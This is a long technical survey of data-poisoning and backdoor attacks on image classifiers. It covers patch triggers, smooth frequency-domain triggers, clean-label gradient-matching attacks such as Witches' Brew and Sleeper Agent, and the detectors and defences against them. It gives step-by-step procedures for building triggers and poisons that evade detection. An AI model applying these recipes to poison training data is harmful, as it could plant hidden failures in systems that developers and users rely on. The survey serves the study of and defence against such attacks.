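The same factor explains why the attack needs false labels. If the attacker stamps a real 1 and keeps its label, the classifier already gives "1" a high probability from the strokes, so the patch weights barely change. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, stamping images of the target class without relabelling them. Even when they stamped a quarter of the class, the poison success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

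### The patches used in tests of unlearning

Papers on unlearning use the same attack with different patches, and the differences are larger than the shared name suggests.

| | Goel and colleagues | Li and colleagues (*Delta-Influence*) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.3% of pixels turned white, bottom right | 3×3 black checkerboard, bottom right |
| Target class | Class zero | Chosen at random |
| Poisons, CIFAR-10 | 500; also 100 and 1,000 | 500 |
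| Poisons, CIFAR-100 | 500; also 100 and 1,000 | 350 |
| Network | ResNet-9 (CIFAR-10), WideResNet-28x10 (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-18 |

A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so 0.3% is only about three of them. In CIFAR-10, class zero is "airplane".

On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues used 125 poisons for their other two attacks but needed 350 to make the patch effective, whereas 100 were enough for Goel and colleagues. The studies differ in the network, the patch and the choice of images, and neither tests which difference matters. The colour may play a part, since a black patch changes little in a corner that is already dark. Li and colleagues also describe an attacker who stamps images from one victim class. If all 350 poisons came from a single CIFAR-100 class, they would be 70% of its training images. (For Imagenette's larger pictures, they enlarged the patch to 22×22 pixels.)

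The number of poisoned images an attack needs affects how easy it looks to undo. If a patch needs several hundred to work, a developer who finds and removes 70% of 350 poisoned images leaves 105, which may be too few to plant the backdoor again.

### Weak points

A black-and-white square in the corner of a photograph is easy to see. An attacker can make it fainter, but then needs more poisons. Turner and colleagues tested this with their own variant of the attack, which keeps the labels correct and also alters the pictures in other ways to make them harder to classify. With a fainter patch, 75 poisons were no longer enough, but 300 were.

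The false label is a more serious weakness, because a defender can look for it without knowing anything about the trigger. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to compute the loss on each image in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average.

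A patch in a fixed position can also fail, because many developers train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images, which moves a corner patch or cuts it off. In the variant with correct labels, this made a patch in one corner almost useless, but repeating the patch in all four corners restored the attack. The standard attack may be less affected, because its false labels push the network more strongly towards relying on the patch.

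A backdoor can also leave traces inside the trained network. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign model that were active only when the trigger was present. Goel and colleagues compared how much each weight mattered for the known poisons with how much it mattered for the rest of the data, and found a few weights with ratios as high as 800. When they swapped labels between two classes instead of adding a patch, no ratio reached 200. A method that shrinks such outlying weights can disable the patch when only a tenth of the poisons are known, though the model loses some accuracy on clean images.

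Recent defences work fairly well against the standard patch attack. In the 2025 revision of their study, Li and colleagues call the patch relatively easy to eliminate, because retraining removed the backdoor even when some poisoned images went undetected. Their method found 99% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images starting from a single misclassified image, but most of the images it flagged were clean. They recommend testing unlearning on the smooth trigger instead.

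Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested *SAGE*, a method that finds poisons by their similarity to a few verified examples, against seven attacks that keep labels correct. They left out the standard attack, BadNets, reasoning that inspection would expose a changed label immediately. Four of the seven attacks are backdoors, and on those every other defence they compared either failed to suppress the attack or discarded too much of the training data. Defences therefore owe much of their success against BadNets to its false labels.

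## How can a trigger be hidden across the whole image?

A smooth-trigger attack uses false labels, as BadNets does, and differs only in the trigger pattern. The attacker adds a faint pattern that covers the whole picture and varies gradually from one pixel to the next, instead of overwriting a few pixels in a corner. Zeng, Park and colleagues designed the smooth trigger in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) after finding that earlier triggers, including some that people could hardly see, left clear traces in a picture's finest detail.

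### Coarse and fine detail as numbers

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. For a picture of $N$ by $N$ pixels with brightness $p_{a,b}$ in row $a$ and column $b$, the coefficient of the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ is

$$D_{u,v} = c(u)\,c(v)\sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1} p_{a,b}\,\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{N}\big(a+\tfrac12\big)u\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{N}\big(b+\tfrac12\big)v\Big],$$

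with $c(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $c(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for $k>0$. (Zeng and colleagues print constants half as large, which shrinks every coefficient by the same factor.) Both frequencies run from 0 to $N-1$, so each colour of a CIFAR image becomes 1,024 coefficients, from which an inverse transform recovers the picture exactly.

The wave with $u = v = 0$ is flat and represents the average brightness. Low-frequency waves look like soft shading, such as a slow change from bright at one edge to dark at the other. High-frequency waves are fine stripes or checkerboards that alternate almost pixel by pixel. Sharp edges, fine texture and grain depend on these high-frequency waves.

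The squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. This total is the picture's energy, and the transform shows what share of it lies at each frequency. The equality can be checked by hand for a row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7. If the last pixel has value 1 and the others are 0, the sum for each frequency $k$ has only one nonzero term, and its square is $1/8$ for $k=0$ and $\tfrac14\cos^2(\pi k/16)$ for the other frequencies.

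| Frequency $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel at the end | 12.50% | 24.05% | 21.34% | 17.28% | 12.50% | 7.72% | 3.66% | 0.95% |
| Half a cosine wave | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper four frequencies hold 12.50 + 7.72 + 3.66 + 0.95 = 24.83% of the bright pixel's energy. The end of the row is the best place to hide such a pixel because it contrasts with a neighbour on only one side. The share is 57% at position 3 and averages exactly 50% over all eight positions.

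The second row of the table is for the pattern $p_a = \cos[\pi(a+\tfrac12)/8]$, which falls smoothly from 0.98 to −0.98. (Negative values darken the picture when the pattern is added to it.) This pattern is the transform's wave with $k=1$. Any two different waves of the transform are orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. For $k=4$, for example, the sum is proportional to 0.98 − 0.83 − 0.56 + 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.56 + 0.83 − 0.98 = 0. The upper four frequencies therefore get none of the pattern's energy.

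Photographs are more like the half-wave than the single pixel, because their colours mostly change gradually and sharp edges take up little of the picture. Zeng and colleagues cite classic measurements in which a component's average strength falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is its frequency, so a component at ten times the frequency is about a hundred times weaker.

### The traces that earlier triggers leave

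The frequency transform is linear, so adding a pattern to a picture adds the pattern's coefficients to the picture's. A photograph's high-frequency coefficients are so small that even a weak pattern can stand out among them.

Zeng and colleagues averaged the coefficients of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and of 1,000 face photographs from PubFig, then did the same after adding triggers from earlier attacks. All eight triggers they examined produced strong high-frequency components. These components also appeared in GTSRB and TSRD, which are datasets of German and Chinese traffic signs.

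How a trigger adds high frequencies depends on how the attacker makes it. A small patch has a sharp border, which needs high frequencies for the same reason as the single bright pixel. Blending a faint cartoon into a photograph creates no such border, but the mixture varies more between neighbouring pixels because the two pictures are unrelated. Some nearly invisible triggers consist of fine noise, which is itself high-frequency. One attack uses a generative network to give faces a false feature such as a smile, and the network leaves traces when it enlarges a small internal code into a full picture.

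A trigger that people can't see may therefore be easy for a program to find. Attackers had been making their triggers faint, but this does not remove the fine detail.

### A detector trained on imitations

A developer cannot tell from an average over thousands of pictures which ones to delete, so Zeng and colleagues trained a second classifier to sort individual pictures into clean and tampered ones. They assumed that the defender knows nothing about the trigger, so they trained on imitations, which they made by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint overlay of another picture to copies of clean pictures. The detector learned to separate the clean pictures from the altered ones by their cosine coefficients. It uses neither the labels nor the model under attack.

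For CIFAR-10, this procedure produced 100,000 training examples, half of them clean. The researchers then tested the detector on real triggers, none of which had appeared in its training data. The table shows the share of triggered images it detected.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.50% | 92.55% | 96.94% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
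| Square from a later attack | 99.82% | 99.94% | 100% |
| Picture of a natural object | 99.61% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.30% | 99.43% | 100% |
| Faint change to many pixels | 99.99% | 100% | not tested |
| Change to a few pixels | 100% | 99.94% | not tested |
| Generated facial feature | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The paper's headline detection rate of 98.50% is the plain average of these 20 numbers. A similar detector using raw pixels detected only 1.4% of the white squares on CIFAR-10, so the transform makes a large difference.

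The detection rate does not count clean pictures that were wrongly flagged. Half of each test set was clean, and the overall accuracy implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 12% of the clean German signs. These errors matter more in a real training set, where poisons are rare. If 500 of 50,000 training images were white-square poisons, a detector with the CIFAR-10 error rates would flag about 450 of them and about 1,140 clean images.

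Moving the detector to a new dataset increases false alarms. When Zeng and colleagues applied their CIFAR-10 detector to the German signs, it still caught 99.6% of the white squares, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies lowered that share to about 17%, but it also reduced detection of the blended cartoon from 96% to 46%.

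Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, had much less success when they used the method to filter training sets and then retrained on what was left. On CIFAR-10, the filter discarded so much data that clean accuracy, averaged over seven attacks tested one at a time, was 33.2%, compared with 91.9% without a defence. On the German signs, accuracy stayed near 97%, but three of the six attacks still succeeded more than 98% of the time. The 98.50% result is good evidence that the traces exist, but much weaker evidence that a developer could clean a dataset with this detector.

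### Building a smooth trigger

An attacker who knows about the traces might blur any pattern and use it as the trigger. Zeng and colleagues tried this with random patches and nature pictures. The blurred patterns succeeded only 75.5% of the time on average, and clean accuracy dropped to 76.3%, about nine points below that of an unpoisoned model. A useful trigger must be both smooth and easy for the network to learn.

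They wrote this aim as an optimisation problem. Let $\delta$ be a change to the pixels and $h$ a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The filtered pattern is $r = \delta * h$, where $*$ stands for applying the filter. The attacker adds it to a picture $x_i$ with strength $s$ and rescales the result:

$$\tilde x_i = M(x_i + s\,r), \qquad M(z) = \frac{z - \min z}{\max z - \min z}.$$

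The rescaling $M$ returns all values to the range from 0 to 1. The usual alternative is to clip values outside that range, but Zeng and colleagues argue that rescaling better preserves the relative sizes of the pattern's values. Rescaling also adds no fine detail, because it scales and shifts every pixel equally. Clipping can leave a visible bend where the pattern hits the limit.

The best pattern for target class $t$ solves

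$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(t, f_{w_p}(\tilde x_i)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w_p = \arg\min_{w}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(y_i, f_w(x_i)\big) + \sum_j \ell\big(t, f_w(\tilde x_j)\big)\Big].$$

The second sum in the brackets runs over the poisoned samples, each with the false label $t$. This is another bilevel problem, since the weights $w_p$ depend on the pattern. Solving it directly would mean training a new network for every candidate pattern. Zeng and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only one classifier, which the attacker trains in advance on clean data:

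1. Start with an empty pattern $r$ and a random target class $t$.
2. Go through the pictures. Whenever the classifier does not yet assign a picture with the pattern to $t$, compute how to change the pixels so as to lower the loss for $t$.
3. Pass this change through the low-pass filter, add it to $r$, and filter $r$ again.
4. After each pass, try the pattern on a sample of pictures and make the most common wrong answer the new target class.
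5. Keep the best pattern so far, and stop once the classifier misreads as many pictures as the attacker wants.

The search has to apply the filter at every step. When it ran freely and only the result was checked, the network's gradients produced isolated spikes that broke the smoothness limit.

To poison a training set, the attacker adds the finished pattern to some of the pictures and changes their labels to $t$. During training, the classifier learns to link the pattern with $t$, since no clean picture has the pattern with a different label.

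Step 4 limits the attacker's choice of target class. A BadNets attacker can pick any class, but here the search determines it, because patterns that fool a classifier on many pictures at once tend to make it assign those pictures to a few dominant classes. An attacker who needs stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs may find that the search produces a different class.

The shortcut also produces a pattern that misleads even a classifier that has not been poisoned, which probably explains why networks learn it so quickly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the poison success rate reached about 95% within one pass through the data, while the model's accuracy on its training set was still below 30%. Repairs are also harder to measure because a model trained only on clean data may misread some pictures with a smooth trigger. A fair test therefore compares the repaired model's poison success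 rate with that of a clean model rather than with zero.

### Success and detectability

Zeng and colleagues tested the trigger on a small convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 85.5%. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the network gave the attacker's answer on 97.25% of the triggered test pictures, and its clean accuracy fell to 84.5%. Results on the German signs were similar, at 97.9% and 97.4%. In both cases the researchers computed the pattern on a network of the same design as the victim's, which favours the attacker.

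The average spectrum of the triggered pictures looked like that of ordinary photographs. On the German signs, the original frequency detector still caught 55% of the triggered pictures, but it also often flagged clean ones.

A defender can respond by retraining the detector. Zeng and colleagues first retrained it on pictures with a simple blurred pattern. It then detected that pattern with 95.7% accuracy but missed other blurred patterns and the smooth trigger. Next they retrained it on 20,000 pictures, half clean and half with the smooth trigger from their own search. Its accuracy on the smooth trigger rose to 82.5%, and it caught 89.4% of pictures with blurred patterns it had not been trained on. Using the detector to reject suspicious test pictures lowered the attack's success rate from 97.25% to 19.7%, and using it to clean the training set lowered the rate to 18.0%.

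Their explanation is that, within the detector, pictures with the smooth trigger lie closer to clean pictures than those with any of the blurred patterns do. A boundary that separates the smooth trigger from clean pictures therefore tends to leave the blurred patterns on the correct side too.

The retraining results show that retraining a detector on a strong trigger helps it against weaker ones, but they do not show that it helps against another strong one. The 82.5% is for the same pattern the detector was retrained on, and a real attacker would run the search again, perhaps on another network, and get a different pattern. A defender who already had a copy of the attacker's pattern could search for it more directly.

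The smooth trigger also defeated Meta Neural Analysis, a defence that inspects finished models using a classifier trained to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. On a network with this trigger, the defence's AUC, the chance that it ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, was 0.078. Guessing would give 0.5, so the defence almost always ranked the clean model as more suspicious. After the researchers added smooth triggers to the classifier's training, the AUC rose to 0.694, but detection accuracy was only 42.9%. They describe this as a small case study.

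### Poison counts, and two meanings of "frequency"

The original experiments poisoned 10% of the training images, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10. *Delta-Influence* uses only 500 for CIFAR-10 and 125 for CIFAR-100. Its patch trigger needed 350 on CIFAR-100, and the smooth pattern's effect on unpoisoned networks may be one reason for the difference. If so few poisoned images are enough, the developer has to find nearly all of them before retraining can remove the backdoor.

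The study calls the method of Zeng and colleagues both the "smooth trigger" and the "frequency trigger". In other papers, "frequency" can mean something else. The "Frequency" attack that Alex and colleagues tested comes from a different group, and adds peaks at chosen points of the cosine transform without requiring them to be smooth. It succeeded 99.97% of the time on CIFAR-10 with no defence, but several standard defences reduced that to below 1%. Confusing the two attacks would therefore make the smooth trigger seem easy to stop.

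### Later frequency-domain attacks

The low-pass filter keeps a trigger out of the high frequencies, but it doesn't select the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) proposed altering those frequencies, with changes too small to see. The paper describes the triggers of Zeng and colleagues as smooth but visible. Their visibility depends on the strength $s$; Zeng and colleagues multiplied their trigger by five to make it show up in print.

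*BadViM* (2025) turns sensitivity into a number. Its target is Vision Mamba, a type of image network that processes patches of the picture in sequence. For each pair of frequencies, the attacker adds a faint wave $P_{u,v}$ to a set $V$ of clean pictures and measures how much the average loss rises:

$$S(u,v) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\Big[\ell\big(y, f(x+\epsilon P_{u,v})\big) - \ell\big(y, f(x)\big)\Big],$$

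where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the wave. The attacker keeps the most sensitive few per cent of the frequencies, fills them with random values, and transforms the result back into a pattern of pixels. This step does not by itself keep the pattern smooth. If the network is sensitive to fine detail, the trigger will contain fine detail, and a frequency detector might catch it.

The attacker in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) overwrites coefficients instead of adding to them, setting the intensity at selected frequencies to fixed values. Changing a single coefficient alters pixels across the whole image, and the paper suggests that such triggers may also work without false labels.

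Both the smooth trigger and *BadViM* need a model to work on. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes an attack for a black-box setting, in which the attacker has no gradients. It uses an evolutionary search to choose which frequency bands to change and how, with a penalty that keeps the changes small. The same penalty limits both the visible change and the change in the spectrum, because the cosine transform preserves distances between pictures. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a review of backdoor research, includes low-frequency attacks among its representative examples for images. It describes them as a particular problem for defences that filter pictures or try to reconstruct the trigger.

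The drawback of low frequencies for the attacker is that people notice soft blotches more easily than faint grain. *FreqDoor* (2026) measures this trade-off in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. After planting a backdoor, the researchers kept the model fixed and restricted the trigger to one range of frequencies at a time. On InstructBLIP, the low-frequency part succeeded 50.4% of the time, the middle part 4.0% and the high part 3.2%. But the high-frequency version was much closer to the original picture, with a similarity of 47.7 decibels compared with 29.2 for the low-frequency version.

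Those decibel values correspond to typical changes of about 1 and about 9 brightness levels out of 255, so the low-frequency trigger was about eight times stronger, which may explain part of its advantage. The experiment also tests only which part of an existing trigger activates the backdoor. A network trained on a purely high-frequency trigger might well learn it. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* offers some support for this, finding that convolutional networks memorise how a trigger's changes are distributed across frequencies and that high-frequency components are more susceptible to perturbation.

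*SFIBA* (2025) confines the trigger to blocks of the image and hides it in both the high- and low-frequency parts of each block. It applies a Fourier transform and then a wavelet transform, which records where in the block each frequency occurs. According to the paper, with either transform alone, a trigger faint enough to be invisible within a block would no longer work.

Some recent defences still look for the high-frequency traces that patch triggers leave. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares clean pictures with copies containing a block of altered pixels, and finds the largest difference in the seventh of its frequency bands. The defence then adds random noise to the high-frequency part of clean pictures and trains the model on them to prepare it for unknown triggers. Like the five alterations in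 the 2021 detector, these noisy pictures imitate a patch far better than they imitate a smooth trigger.

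## How can correctly labelled images make a model misread one chosen picture?

A backdoor attacker has to get the trigger onto a picture when the model is in use. An attacker who wants the model to misread a single picture need only alter training images. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker wants it to classify one particular suitcase as safe, and can slightly alter a small part of the training set. A person looks at every training image and labels it correctly. The trained system passes its tests and works normally on other luggage, but classifies the attacker's suitcase as safe.

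The picture of the suitcase is an ordinary photograph with no trigger added. In a BadNets attack, the same patch appears on training and test pictures, so a developer who finds it on one can look for it on the other. In Witches' Brew, each poisoned training image has its own faint pattern, and none of these patterns appears on the test picture, so a developer who searched the training set for something copied from the test picture would find nothing.

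### Two nested optimisations

Suppose the attacker wants the model to assign the unaltered test image $x^*$ to class $t$, and can alter the first $k$ of the $N$ training images. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to the pixels of image $x_i$, whose label $y_i$ stays correct. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(t, f_{w(\delta)}(x^*)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w(\delta) = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, f_w(x_i+\delta_i)\big),$$

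with $\delta_i = 0$ for every image after the $k$th. The problem on the right is ordinary training, which finds weights that fit the poisoned data. The problem on the left is the attacker's search for changes that make those weights misread $x^*$. Since $x^*$ is not in the training set, the changes can affect it only through the weights.

To keep the changes hard to see, the attacker alters each colour value in a poisoned image by at most $\varepsilon$ brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 16$, about 6% of the range.

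Zeng and colleagues also faced a nested problem with their smooth trigger, but they could design the trigger on a network they had already trained on clean data. That shortcut relies on adding the trigger to the test picture. Here the test picture must stay unchanged, so the attacker has to predict how the poisons will affect training.

For some simple models, such as logistic regression, researchers can solve the nested problem directly. In a deep network, every training step passes on the effects of all the earlier ones. If $w_s$ are the weights after step $s$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_s$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $L$, the effect of a pixel change on the weights grows according to

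$$\frac{\partial w_{s+1}}{\partial \delta} = (I - \eta H_s)\,\frac{\partial w_s}{\partial \delta} - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial \delta}.$$

An exact answer requires following this through the whole training run, which is roughly 100,000 steps in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020). Each pass through the run yields only one small improvement to the poisons, and the attacker needs many. Numerical errors also build up over so many steps. Even an exact answer would apply to only one training run, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights or image order, which are random. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2017 attempt to differentiate through training worked on simple models but not on deep networks.

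### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) avoided the nested problem with a rule of thumb. The last layer of a classifier does not work on pixels. It works on features, the numbers $\phi(x)$ that the layer before it produces, and pictures with similar features usually get the same answer. The attacker takes a base image $x_b$ from class $t$ and looks for a poison that resembles $x_b$ in its pixels and $x^*$ in its features:

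$$x_p = \arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2.$$

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains the two terms. Closeness in pixels makes a person label the poison as class $t$, while closeness in features makes the network represent it much like the chosen image. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose $x^*$ is an airplane and the base image is a frog. The poison looks like a frog and is labelled "frog", but a clean model would call it an airplane because it has an airplane's features. Training on the poison shifts the boundary between the classes until it lies on the frog side, along with the real airplane, which has similar features. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes how the attacker can also surround the airplane in feature space with several such poisons.

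This works only if $\phi$ stays nearly the same after the attacker has used it, as it does when the victim downloads a public network and retrains only its last layer. If the victim trains from new random weights, the network computes different features and the poison is no longer close to the airplane in feature space. When Geiping and colleagues tried the feature-collision objective on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, it succeeded in 1.25% of runs.

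### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues returned to the nested problem and approximated it. Their attacker simulates only two training steps on the poisoned data, checks how strongly the resulting weights favour the wrong answer for $x^*$, and differentiates back through those two steps to improve the pixels:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\nabla_w L(w_0,\delta), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \eta\nabla_w L(w_1,\delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \gamma\,\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{\text{adv}}(x^*, t; w_2).$$

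Here $\gamma$ is the size of the pixel update and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer class $t$.

Poisons made on one surrogate network were fitted to that network at that stage of its training, and failed on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. After every update to the poisons, each surrogate trained on clean data for one more epoch (one pass through the data), and any surrogate that had finished training restarted from new random weights. Poisons that pushed all 24 surrogates towards misreading the chosen picture were more likely to work at whatever stage of the victim model's training they were used.

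MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. Making 500 CIFAR-10 poisons against a small network took about six GPU-hours, but the computation required grows quickly with the size of the dataset and the network. Geiping and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on MetaPoison, estimated that the attack takes as much computation as nearly 8,900 epochs of normal training, and that it would take over 500 GPU-days for ImageNet and a ResNet-18.

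### Matching the gradient

An attacker with no limits could simply add $x^*$ to the training set with the false label $t$. Its gradient, $g = \nabla_w \ell(t, f_w(x^*))$, would then drive the weights towards the wrong answer at every pass. Witches' Brew imitates this gradient with other pictures. If $g_i(\delta_i) = \nabla_w \ell(y_i, f_w(x_i+\delta_i))$ is the gradient of a poisoned image with its correct label, the attacker minimises

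$$B(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle g,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(\delta_i)\big\rangle}{\|g\|\,\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(\delta_i)\big\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the wanted gradient and the sum of the poisons' gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which helps because these change greatly during training and no fixed set of poisons could match them throughout.

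Suppose a network has only two weights and the wanted gradient is $(1, 0)$. Two poisons have the gradients $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Both gradients have length 1, so each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the wanted gradient. Each poison pushes the first weight in the useful direction but pushes the second weight more strongly in a useless one. The useless parts cancel when the gradients are added, so the sum is $(1.2, 0)$ and its similarity is 1. Neither image has to imitate the chosen picture well, and a developer who examined one alone would see only part of the effect.

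With more poisons, each can contribute much less. Suppose $k$ gradients of equal length each have similarity $c$ with the wanted one, and the rest of each gradient points in a direction unrelated to the others. The sum then has similarity

$$\frac{kc}{\sqrt{k^2c^2 + k(1-c^2)}}.$$

For 500 poisons with a similarity of only 0.05 each, this comes to about 0.75. Real gradients are not this unrelated to one another, but the calculation shows how hundreds of faint changes can add up.

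The procedure needs one trained network, whose weights stay fixed:

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one.
2. Choose $k$ training images that belong to class $t$, and give each a random change within the bound.
3. Shift, crop and perhaps flip the poisoned images at random, as the victim's training program is likely to do.
4. Compute $B$, adjust the pixels to lower it, and cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.
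5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of 250 times. Do the whole search from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $B$.

The calculation uses only the poisoned images, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. Making poisons for ImageNet this way took less than four GPU-hours.

### Why ordinary training completes the attack

Write $L_{\text{adv}}(w) = \ell(t, f_w(x^*))$ for the loss that the attacker wants to be small. When the victim takes a training step, it changes by approximately

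$$L_{\text{adv}}(w - \eta\nabla L) - L_{\text{adv}}(w) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}, \nabla L\rangle.$$

If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, their inner product is positive. A small enough gradient descent step on the victim's loss then lowers the attacker's loss too, although $x^*$ is not in the victim's training data.

Clean images usually counteract the poisons. In the two-weight example, suppose the clean images in a batch contribute $(-0.5, 2)$ to the gradient. Their similarity with the wanted gradient is −0.24, so training on them alone makes the wrong answer less likely. Adding the two poisons gives $(0.7, 2)$, with a similarity of 0.33, so the step makes the wrong answer more likely.

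Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for plain gradient descent. If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients and $C$ limits how fast the slope of $L_{\text{adv}}$ can change, the attacker's loss falls whenever

$$\eta\, C < \cos\theta\ \frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla L\|}.$$

(The paper's main text prints this ratio upside down, but the proof in its appendix gives it correctly.) If the cosine also stays above some positive number for the rest of training, the weights approach a point where the slope of $L_{\text{adv}}$ is zero. The proof does not guarantee that the model misreads $x^*$ there. Its main assumption, that the gradients stay aligned, is also strong, because the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights. The evidence that alignment lasts is that the average similarity measured between the wanted gradient and the batch gradient stayed positive throughout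 training in a poisoned ResNet-18, but turned negative after the first phase in a clean one.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random cases, each with its own test image, target class and set of 500 training images to alter (a poison rate of 1%). They trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset, so every percentage in the table is based on 80 networks.

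| Attack | ResNet-18, $\varepsilon = 16$ | Six-layer network, $\varepsilon = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90.00% | 86.25% |
| MetaPoison | 42.50% | 35.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% | 52.50% |

Bullseye Polytope is a later feature-collision attack. MetaPoison did worse on the small network with the looser bound, so the table gives its result for that network with $\varepsilon = 16$.

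Poisons made without random cropping and flipping succeeded every time against victims who also trained without it, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who used it. When the attacker also cropped and flipped the poisons while making them, the latter rate rose to 91.25%.

The bound also affected the success rate. On a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues with 100 fixed cases and $\varepsilon = 8$, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11, two other common networks. Making the poisons on six networks, two of each design, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. None of the four older attacks in the comparison succeeded more than 4% of the time against any network.

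On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, poisoning 0.05% of them with $\varepsilon = 8$ made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misread the chosen image in eight of ten cases. The researchers trained only one network per case. All the poisons come from the target class, and because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, an average class holds 0.1% of the images. Poisoning 0.05% of the images therefore alters about half of the target class.

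They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They poisoned 0.1% of the images and used a looser bound of 32 on pixel changes, which allowed more visible alterations. For one test image, the attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but was the top answer in only one.

The experiments tested two defences available in 2020. One removes outliers, the training images whose features lie far from the rest of their class. With 4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, which is 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class, a filter that discarded 500 images caught an average of 248 poisons. Discarding 500 images from that class at random would catch about 200. The other defence, differentially private training, adds noise to the gradients to limit how much any one image can affect the model. It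 brought the attack's success rate below 15% only when it also lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Sleeper Agent: a trigger that training never shows

An attack on one picture is of little use to someone who wants many pictures misread, and gradient matching often fails when the attacker gives it several at once. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, kept the method but changed the gradient to be matched. They took pictures from a victim class, stamped a small colourful patch on them, and averaged the gradients that would make the model assign the stamped pictures to class $t$:

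$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_w \ell\big(t, f_w(x_j + p)\big),$$

where $p$ is the patch and $K$ is the number of pictures. The poisons are again faintly altered images of class $t$ with correct labels, and the patch appears in none of them. They push the weights in roughly the direction that stamped, falsely labelled pictures would have pushed them, so the trained model responds to a patch that it has never met.

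The result is a backdoor, but unlike with BadNets, a developer who finds the patch on a misread picture cannot use it to find the poisoned images.

Two additions proved important. The attacker poisons the images of class $t$ whose gradients are longest, since these have the most effect on training. The attacker also retrains the surrogate four times on the unfinished poisons, so that the later adjustments fit a model that has already met them. With random patch positions, the basic attack succeeded on 34.0% of stamped CIFAR-10 pictures, and with both additions on 85.3%. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for an unpoisoned model. Success fell steadily with fewer poisons:

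| Poisoned images | 50 | 100 | 250 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped pictures assigned to class $t$ | 24.7% | 49.8% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 85.3% |

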